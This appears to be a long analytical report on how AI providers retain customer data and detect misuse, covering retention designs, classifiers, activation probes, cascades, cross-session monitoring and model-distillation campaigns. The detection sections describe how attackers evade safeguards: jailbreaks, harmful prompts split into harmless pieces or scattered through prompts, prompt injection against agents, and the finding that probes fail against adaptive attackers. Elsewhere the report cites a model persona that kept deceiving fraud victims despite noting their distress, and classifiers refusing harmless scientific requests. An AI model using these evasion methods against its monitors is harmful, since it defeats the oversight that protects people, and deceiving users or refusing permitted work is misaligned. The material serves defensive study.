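The fourth step doesn't follow from the first three without assuming that the record must be text, that the provider must hold it, and that the provider's staff must be able to read it. Anthropic's first design was based on all three assumptions, but restricted staff access. The later designs from OpenAI and Anthropic still keep text, but let the customer hold it or allow only software to read it.

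### June 2026: Anthropic keeps the text for 30 days

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company finished an internal report in April 2026 on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. On 9 June, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention for "Covered Models", which are models whose abilities call for extra safeguards. The first two were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule applied on every cloud platform that sold them, though the retained text stays with the cloud company on Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform.

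ZDR customers who wanted these models had to turn on retention for a workspace, while their other workspaces kept ZDR. Inside the 30 days, the system works in four stages:

1. Automated systems analyse prompts and answers together, across many requests.
2. If they flag something, one of a small set of approved reviewers may open it.
3. Each time a reviewer does so, the system adds an entry to an audit log that reviewers can't alter or suppress.
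4. The system deletes the text after 30 days, unless it has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

Anthropic has since changed its description of the second stage. In June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed staff to read conversations only if they were flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. Reviewers' tools also prevented copying, exporting and downloading. The current version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, mentions flagged content only as an example of when staff may read conversations, and no longer describes the tools. The practice may be the same, but the new wording gives Anthropic more discretion. In June, Anthropic's *Covered Models* also set 30 days as the minimum retention period, not the maximum.

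Eligible customers can supply their own encryption key. As Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains, the customer's cloud provider then logs every operation Anthropic performs with that key. Anthropic doesn't control this log, so it is better evidence than a log Anthropic keeps about itself.

The company expected customers to dislike the rule. In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, the company predicted "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt the rule too. OpenAI took a different approach that same month.

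### August 2026: OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's existing ZDR checks evaluated each interaction alone. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that compares related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. In the version for ZDR customers:

1. The customer sets up encrypted storage on infrastructure it controls, and its prompts and answers go there.
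2. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
3. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity. The customer receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides from the category and severity whether to act against the account.
5. The customer investigates in its own records, and may send OpenAI the text if it wants to appeal.

In a second version, now called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted logs that people may review only if the law requires it. The August preview had described keys that customers would hold and OpenAI's staff would have no copy of.

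OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer and move that customer to the second version. This can happen with a new model even if the customer is already approved for ZDR. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can impose a stricter arrangement called Safety Retention, under which its staff may read content that classifiers flag.

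### September to November 2026: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* reported that, the day after OpenAI's preview, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said the company was also preparing to monitor data on customers' own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described the design in September. Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready, and the public beta began in late November.

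Customers can adopt each of three parts separately: storage in their own cloud account, their own encryption keys, and review by software alone. The software checks a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. When it finds a pattern, it opens what Anthropic calls a Safety Case.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that a Safety Case contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the Safety Case from storage or through an API, and can then look up the conversations in its own data store. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment.

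| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing, customer storage | Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | Customer | OpenAI | Customer, in its cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic; the customer if eligible and willing | Customer | Customer, in the August preview | Customer, if it chooses to |
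| What runs on the text | Automated checks across requests | Automated checks across related interactions | The same | Automated checks on a rolling window |
| What signal leaves | Flagged conversations go to reviewers | Category and severity go to OpenAI, the full alert to the customer | The same | A Safety Case without prompts or answers goes to the customer |
| Who reviews an alert | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement | The same | Customer |
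| Who pays for storage | Anthropic or the cloud company | Presumably the customer | Presumably OpenAI | Customer |

Storage shouldn't cost the hospital much. If it drafted 10,000 letters a day at 3,000 tokens each, a month of text would come to roughly 3.6 gigabytes, which would cost cents to store at ordinary cloud prices. Cloud companies also charge for reads, writes and moving data out. A software company with thousands of coding agents would produce far more text.

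The system's larger drawback is that customers lose features. Under the zero data retention (ZDR) form of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs and doesn't run sessions on its managed agent service. A customer that supplies its own key also can't use output schemas with Covered Models. The hospital's research team, which relies on batches, would have to stay in a separate arrangement or send its 40,000 records one at a time.

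#### When the customer is the problem

Alerting the customer works well when a key is stolen, because the hospital wants to catch the thief and can recognise its own doctors' work. It works badly when the customer is the abuser, because the dating-app operator would be alerted to its own fraud. OpenAI's design handles this better in principle, since the company still learns the category and severity and can close the account. Both companies also restrict these systems to eligible customers, which should exclude many throwaway accounts.

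Attacks spread across customers are harder to detect. The hacktivist who rotated requests among stolen keys would leave a small part of the campaign in each key owner's storage. To find the whole campaign, the software would have to compare signals from several companies' stores, and more detailed signals would reveal more about each company.

### What customers objected to

*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an anonymous adviser to companies adopting AI who described an "almost allergic reaction" to the 30-day rule. The adviser had little reason to exaggerate, since their firm works closely with Anthropic, but this is still one person's impression.

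According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and other privacy rules. This overstates the GDPR's restrictions, since it covers personal data and allows storage with a lawful basis and a suitable time limit. But a hospital that has promised patients that no outside company keeps their letters would break that promise even if the GDPR allowed the storage.

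Companies also had practical concerns. They told Anthropic that each new vendor storing their data meant notifying all their customers and updating contracts. Rules also restrict who may read privileged legal material and drug-safety reports, so companies wanted their own trained staff to review alerts. Bank security chiefs wanted to know when, if ever, a human could look at the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Letting customers store the data and review alerts themselves addresses most of these concerns.

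Executives also feared that AI companies would learn their trade secrets. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that customers have to reveal their knowledge to AI companies in addition to paying them. His warning deserves a little less weight because Microsoft sells competing products. OpenAI and Anthropic reply that they don't train on business customers' data without permission. Security experts told Forlini that a provider might learn from how customers work without training on their text, which the promise about training doesn't cover.

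A company that trusts neither provider can run an open-weight model on its own machines. No provider can then read its logs, but the company needs more technical skill, may get a weaker model and has to do its own monitoring.

### What outsiders can't verify

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests asking where a company stores private data, how long it keeps it and what it does with it. With customer-held storage, the hospital can check where the copy in its own account is stored and for how long. It still largely has to trust the provider about how the data is used, because monitoring software must decrypt encrypted text before scanning it. The hospital's key log may show when the provider used the key, but not what the software did with the letter afterwards or whether it made a copy.

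In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali discusses two techniques that could replace some of this trust. *Confidential computing* runs a program in a protected part of a chip's memory that the machine's operator can't read. With *remote attestation*, the chip signs a fingerprint of the program it is running. A hospital could refuse to release its key unless the fingerprint matched that of a version an auditor had examined.

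Updates complicate this because any change to the program changes the fingerprint. Providers need to update their detectors quickly when attackers evade them, but each time the hospital would have to wait for an auditor or approve the new version unseen. Tetali lists software updates as an open problem, along with appeals, incidents and which components customers still have to trust.

A narrow signal is easier to reason about. If OpenAI used 20 categories and four levels of severity, an alert could take 80 forms and carry just over six bits, less than one typed letter. Somebody who controlled the software could still leak text through alerts, but a short paragraph would take about a thousand of them, and the customer would presumably notice.

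Outsiders also can't tell how well any of these systems detects misuse, because customers see the alerts but not the attacks that the software missed. It is also unclear how Anthropic's two-year rule for flagged text fits with the new design. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data is in the customer's storage, but Anthropic lists flagged content as an exception "regardless of arrangement". A hospital would benefit from settling this in its contract.

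### Summaries of everybody's traffic

Providers also want to know how people use their models in general, which they can learn without reading individual conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's method. A model extracts the topic and other features of each conversation, and software groups similar conversations. A model then writes a description of each group, leaving out private details. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts and checks the remaining descriptions for personal information. An analyst might see the description "drafting letters to landlords" and the percentage of conversations in that group, but not the letters themselves.

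Clio reconstructed the known mix of topics in a set of synthetic conversations with 94% accuracy. It also found a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce search engine spam, although each conversation looked acceptable on its own. Anthropic has since used the method on API traffic for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use AI at work.

Clio relies on instructions and checks to get models to leave out private details. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to give a mathematical guarantee that the results would be almost equally likely with or without any one record.

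Neither method can establish whether a particular account is misusing the API. The person who spent an hour drafting a grant application on orthopoxviruses would be placed in a large group about grant writing, or in a group too small to keep. Lowering the minimum group size would make that person easier to find, but it would do the same for every patient with a rare disease. Summaries can help a provider locate coordinated abuse, but to close the spam accounts, Anthropic had to trace the group back to individual accounts, which requires records that identify them.

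### Duties to keep and duties to delete

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Both the company that supplies such a system and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

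Most uses of a model API fall outside these rules. The hospital's letter application probably does too, but a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency is on the Act's list. If the hospital builds that tool on a model API, it will need to keep its own logs, because the model provider's logs may last 30 days or, under ZDR, contain no text.

The GDPR, by contrast, requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The AI Act requires records of events, not whole conversations, so the hospital could keep the time, software version, urgency score and any correction by a nurse for six months, and delete the conversation sooner. But if the tool ranks a heart attack as minor, the explanation may lie in how the patient described the pain. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance which details it would need to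 investigate a mistake, and write down why it keeps them.

A court can order a provider to keep logs past their scheduled deletion, even if the customer wants them deleted. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. The order covered API customers' data until that September, except for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had no logs of their content to preserve. Under newer designs, a customer such as a hospital may hold these logs itself, so a court could order it to produce them.

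## Detecting harmful use

A provider that keeps records of its traffic must still choose how much of it a detector examines at once: a single request, a conversation, an account's full history, or several accounts together. Each broader level can reveal harm that is not visible at the level before it.

| What the detector judges | Example | Why the level below misses it |
|---|---|---|
| One request | A man asks for an email in which a bank tells a pensioner to confirm her password | A real bank could have written any one of the sentences |
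| A conversation | A man writes that his former partner has moved to get away from him, then asks how to find an address from a phone number | The second question is ordinary on its own |
| An account | A procurement manager in Moscow asks for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, which together route goods around European trade controls | Each request looks like routine office work |
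| A group of accounts | Two hundred accounts each request five appeals for the same invented charity | Five letters is light use |

The Moscow case is real, and comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. The other three are invented.

Judging more traffic together isn't always better, because it requires longer records, which some customers won't allow, and mixes harmful work with harmless work. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russia-based team that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, but eight of the accounts showed only ordinary freelance work. A detector that flagged all nine would correctly identify the team but misclassify the work on most of the accounts.

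### Classifiers that read the text

The most common detector is a classifier that reads the prompt, the answer or both. Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on examples that a model generates from written rules about what is allowed and forbidden. The first version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a test on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

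Checking the prompt and the answer separately turned out to be a weakness. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe attackers who scattered a harmful question through a harmless-looking prompt, or got the model to answer in terms that made sense only when read with the prompt. The Anthropic researchers switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt and repeats the check as the model writes.

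Invited testers then attacked both designs with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. They tried to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which cost 50% more to run.

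### Probes that read the model's activity

A probe doesn't read the text at all. As a model processes each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations, and a probe turns them into a score:

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. A high score means the activations resemble those the model had while processing harmful examples.

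Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has already computed. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe adds about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Only the provider can use this method, because a deployer that buys API access normally doesn't receive the activations.

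Scores for single tokens can vary sharply. The word "poison" in a question about slugs might produce a high score, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average afterwards. Averaging over too much text makes harmful content easy to miss. One harmful sentence in a prompt with 900,000 tokens of ordinary code hardly changes the average.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues studied this problem at Google DeepMind, using requests for help with cyberattacks, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The probe they selected averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. They compared it with a probe that averages over the whole prompt, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to act as a classifier.

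| | Whole-prompt probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests wrongly flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary coding | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Legitimate security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Harmful requests missed* | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
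| Harm that builds up over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests that another model had disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe does about as well as Flash on short requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It is much worse when the harm emerges gradually or someone has disguised it. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini, though Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

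The error rates also depend on where the researchers set the alarm threshold, which is partly a judgment about how much inconvenience to different users matters. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and false alarms on legitimate security questions less than half as heavily as missed attacks. A provider that sold mainly to security firms would presumably choose different weights.

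### Why most alarms are false

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is just under 1%.

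A second detector can examine only what the first one flagged. Say it keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first detector | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second detector | about 90 | about 100 | 47% |

If each alert took ten minutes to review, handling the first detector's alerts would take about 210 people working eight-hour days. The second detector's alerts would take only four people, but it would miss ten harmful requests a day instead of five.

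Before any screening, the odds that a request is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 95% / 0.1% = 950 for the first detector and 95% / 1% = 95 for the second. Flags from both detectors multiply the odds by 90,250, to roughly 0.9 to 1, or about a 47% chance that the request is harmful.

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. They probably don't, because both tend to wrongly flag the same requests. If the provider measured the second detector's 1% on ordinary traffic, that figure probably understates how often the detector wrongly flags harmless requests that the first has already flagged. In the DeepMind tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests but 14.1% of legitimate security questions. If the first detector's 10,000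 false alarms were all security questions and the second also flagged 14.1% of them, about 1,400 would remain and precision would be 6%.

A provider can avoid assuming that two detectors err independently by measuring the second on requests that the first has flagged. It can also combine detectors of different kinds. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, a probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. The probe and classifier may still not be independent, but averaging their scores stopped more attacks than using either alone.

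### Cascades in production

A two-stage system with a cheap first detector is called a cascade. It saves money as well as reviewers' time, since the expensive detector runs on only a fraction of the traffic. In Anthropic's version, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores.

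Google DeepMind's experimental cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. Requests below the lower threshold go through, those above the upper one are flagged, and only those in between are sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade used Flash on about 8% of requests and made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. The probe can flag a request by itself, whereas in Anthropic's cascade the second classifier always contributes to the decision to flag.

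Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, including the two described earlier:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
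| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in cost. The 2025 version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If the separate classifiers cost about as much as that version, the final system would add less than 1%.

The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with about 3.7 expected at the rate they found them in the separate classifiers. If that rate had not changed, they would still have had roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments to testers during the testing, which makes the comparison imperfect. Still, in an estimated 1,736 hours of work, nobody found a universal jailbreak (a single method that worked on all eight questions) for the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme did find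 some for the earlier two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement didn't come from the probe or the cascade. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and includes both correct and mistaken refusals. At that rate, the imaginary provider above would refuse 5,000 requests a day. Even if those included all 100 harmful requests, 98% of the refusals would go to people who had done nothing wrong. Those people would probably include many biologists, since the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

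### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

In January 2025, a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, all of which a hobby shooter might also ask about.

Stricter screening of individual requests can't detect harmful work that is split into ordinary-looking requests. If honest users ask a question as often as attackers do, seeing it doesn't change the odds of harm. The evidence comes from the combination of requests. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance tools, but that its safeguards performed less consistently when the developer divided the work among smaller sessions.

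Brown and colleagues took one set of questions that leading models refused and another that the models answered. They had a small model break both sets into simpler questions, then tested whether a classifier could tell which of these came from the refused set. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, scored 0.60 on the simpler questions and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on similar examples raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

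#### Keeping a file on each user

Brown and colleagues then judged whole users, each with 10 to 400 past prompts. Their system kept up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts and had a language model read them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for a large model, Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the small trained classifier. A more capable model seems better at working out what the prompts imply together. Every classifier produced many more false positives when the attacker mixed in harmless requests.

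Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, keep a list of what each user has obtained instead of a selection of prompts. Experts first break down a harmful project into its parts. For a phishing scam, these might be a fake login page, an email template and hosting instructions. A model then reads the answers from each session and marks which parts they supplied:

| Session | Login page | Email template | Hosting instructions |
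|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| User's total | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A part counts once however often it appears, and the system flags users who have collected a large enough share. Isak and Dressman tested it on 336 user histories. Their percentages fit an even split between attacks and harmless histories, which would give these counts:

| Method | Attacks caught, out of 168 | False alarms, out of 168 |
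|---|---|---|
| Judge each session alone | 75 | 3 |
| Read the 20 most suspicious messages together | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet's list of parts | 126 | 6 |

Looking across sessions clearly helps. The two methods that do so differ by only five attacks, too few to show which is better. Magnet's precision of about 95% depends on half the histories being attacks. If 100 of 100,000 users were abusive, the same error rates would give 75 true alarms and nearly 3,600 false ones, a precision of 2%.

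Magnet can find only projects that the experts have already broken down into parts. It also never removes parts from an account's list, so a web designer who builds login pages and email newsletters for a living would eventually have most of them. Similarly, if the housing charity sent no code for each tenant, the detector would combine the requests of several thousand people and could assemble a plot that none of them had in mind. An attacker with several accounts causes the opposite error, a missed detection, because each account's list stays short.

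More history doesn't necessarily make a detector better. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, was 0.93 when the model read a ranked selection of messages and 0.81 when it read the full log. The test covered only 54 scenarios, but it suggests that a provider could send less of a customer's text to the detector and get better results.

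#### Catching an agent in time

The timing of an alarm also matters when monitoring agents. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe an agent that commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 of a task and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 is too late to stop the passwords from being sent, but a reviewer alerted at message 1 would have nothing to examine.

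The researchers used an AI model to write about 6,200 such records and tested monitors that were allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless tasks. The table shows results for harmful tasks that a user had split into pieces.

| What the monitor sees and judges | Harmful tasks flagged | Flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole history, judging what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% |
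| The whole history, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. An early flag may still prevent harm, and it isn't an extra false alarm because the task turns out to be harmful. But most of the early flags the researchers inspected concerned preparatory steps, which would make it hard for a provider to justify stopping the customer.

The monitor's instructions mattered even more for prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides commands for the agent in a web page or email it reads. The monitor that judged the tasks as a whole had an AUC of 0.52, close to guessing. When it was given the same history but told to judge the agent's actions, it reached 0.99. The user in these cases is innocent, so looking for a guilty user doesn't reveal the attack.

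All these figures come with a high rate of false alarms. A provider hosting 100,000 harmless agent tasks a day would flag up to 10,000 of them.

Monitors built on most of the models still flagged 28 to 48% of the tasks when the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. That makes sense for a monitor meant to stop the agent, but a provider judging an account may still want to know what the user asked for. One refusal is weak evidence of misuse, since people are curious and models refuse harmless requests. Repeated rewording of the same refused request is much stronger evidence, and *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for this pattern.

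### The dating apps

Even a full account history may not contain the fact that makes a use harmful. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 fake dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas running on Claude talked to at least 25,000 people. About three in four profiles were AI, and the rest were paid workers, who provided the video calls and social media contacts that made the apps seem genuine. Users bought coins to keep the conversations going.

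A detector would have had trouble at every level. A single request was for a friendly reply to a message. A conversation showed a persona flirting with someone, under instructions to stay in character and never admit to being automated. A legitimate role-play app might give the same instructions, but its customers would know they were talking to a machine. The evidence that these users didn't know was in the apps' advertising, not in any exchange.

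One clue in the traffic was that Claude occasionally mentioned the harm in its reasoning, for example when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, although it continued in character. A single mention proves little, but if even one in 1,000 of the network's 2.36 million messages had led to one, there would have been more than 2,000. A monitor that counted these mentions for each account could have sent the case to a reviewer, who could then have looked up the apps.

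The studio also used Claude to build the apps, which invented likes and visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. Seeing both the code and the conversations would have made the fraud much easier to recognise, but a reviewer would first have had to link the accounts involved. Most of the accounts belonged to reseller networks. Anthropic says its general measures against account abuse often disrupt these networks, which can stop a fraud like this one before anyone has understood it.

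No single AI company had all the evidence. The studio used another company's model to suggest replies for the paid workers and a third model to make profile pictures. In a similar case, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia. Its operators used an automated chatbot and also typed prompts into ChatGPT. Typed prompts may give a provider more evidence, because a scammer who asks for help has to explain what he wants.

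### When the same request is attack or defence

Some requests are harmful or useful depending on who sends them. A hospital's security team and a criminal might both ask a model to confirm that a flaw in the hospital's software can be exploited. If 95 defenders and five criminals send identical text, a detector that reads only the text must treat them all alike, however well it is trained. It will either block the 95 defenders or let the five criminals through.

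Providers vet some customers and refuse fewer of their requests. Customers who haven't been vetted can still use Anthropic's general models to look for flaws in their own source code.

Knowing the caller helps a provider interpret a flag. DeepMind's selected probe flagged 91.4% of short attack requests and 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, so if a request is either an attack or ordinary coding, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by about 130. The probe also flagged 6.7% of legitimate security questions, so if the request is either an attack or a legitimate security question, a flag multiplies the odds by only about 14.

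Suppose the odds that a security question is malicious are 1 to 10,000 when it comes from a verified firm, and 1 to 100 when it comes from a day-old account behind an anonymising server. If the question is flagged, the chance that it is malicious rises to about one in 700 for the firm and one in eight for the new account. It would be reasonable to let the firm's request through and hold the other for review, even if their wording were identical. However, someone using a stolen key from the firm would be treated as leniently as the firm itself.

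Harmful use is even harder to detect in biology, because knowing who the caller is may not reveal their purpose. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affected how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Such work can help vaccine developers but can also make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further because the research appeared to be civilian but the application listed a military institute as its location, even though the classifier had already blocked every exchange.

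The investigation uncovered a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its developer had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. When one provider's model refuses a request, the work can therefore continue on another model, where the first provider can't monitor it.

Anthropic later searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. So even after filtering by institution, someone still had to read the work to decide which projects were dangerous.

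## Detecting model extraction spread over many accounts

Reading a customer's queries is much less useful for detecting model extraction than for detecting dangerous research, because any single extraction query could be innocent. The signs of extraction are in the volume and pattern of queries, and an attacker can make these harder to notice by splitting the queries among thousands of accounts.

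### The documented campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it accused seven Chinese companies, including the same three.

| Accused | Period | Exchanges (at least) | Accounts | What Anthropic says the company collected or did |
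|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 | Reasoning, and grades for other answers |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | Part of the 24,000 | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | Part of the 24,000 | Coding agents and tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Replayed its own customers' saved conversations |
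| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning for its Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day relay | Forwarded customers' requests and saved some of the answers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | Had Claude clean up reasoning already captured from it |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | Not given | Forwarded selected customers' requests and extracted reasoning |

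Anthropic's September report gives no count for MiniMax's relay or for SenseTime, which bought saved conversations from data vendors.

Other US developers have made similar accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to harvest outputs. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

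Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' accusations groundless. A spokesperson said that distillation is a common, neutral technique that US companies use too. Anthropic doesn't dispute this, but it objects to fake accounts and copying without permission, and the ministry doesn't rebut that complaint by defending distillation in general.

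DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state-run *Global Times* in June. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who saw the accusation as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

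Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic describes the kinds of evidence it used but hasn't published the account records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The government advisory is independent support only to the extent that the agencies had their own information. It also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the agencies infer the Chinese government's awareness without presenting direct evidence. Large-scale copying is probably happening, since several developers report similar campaigns, but the exact counts and the company behind each campaign are less certain.

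### 470 requests a day, or six

Alibaba's campaign and Moonshot's relay both used thousands of accounts, but the average account in each carried a very different load:

Alibaba: 151,000,000 exchanges ÷ (92 days × 3,500 accounts) ≈ 470 per account per day

Moonshot: 300,000 requests ÷ (10 days × 5,380 accounts) ≈ 6 per account per day

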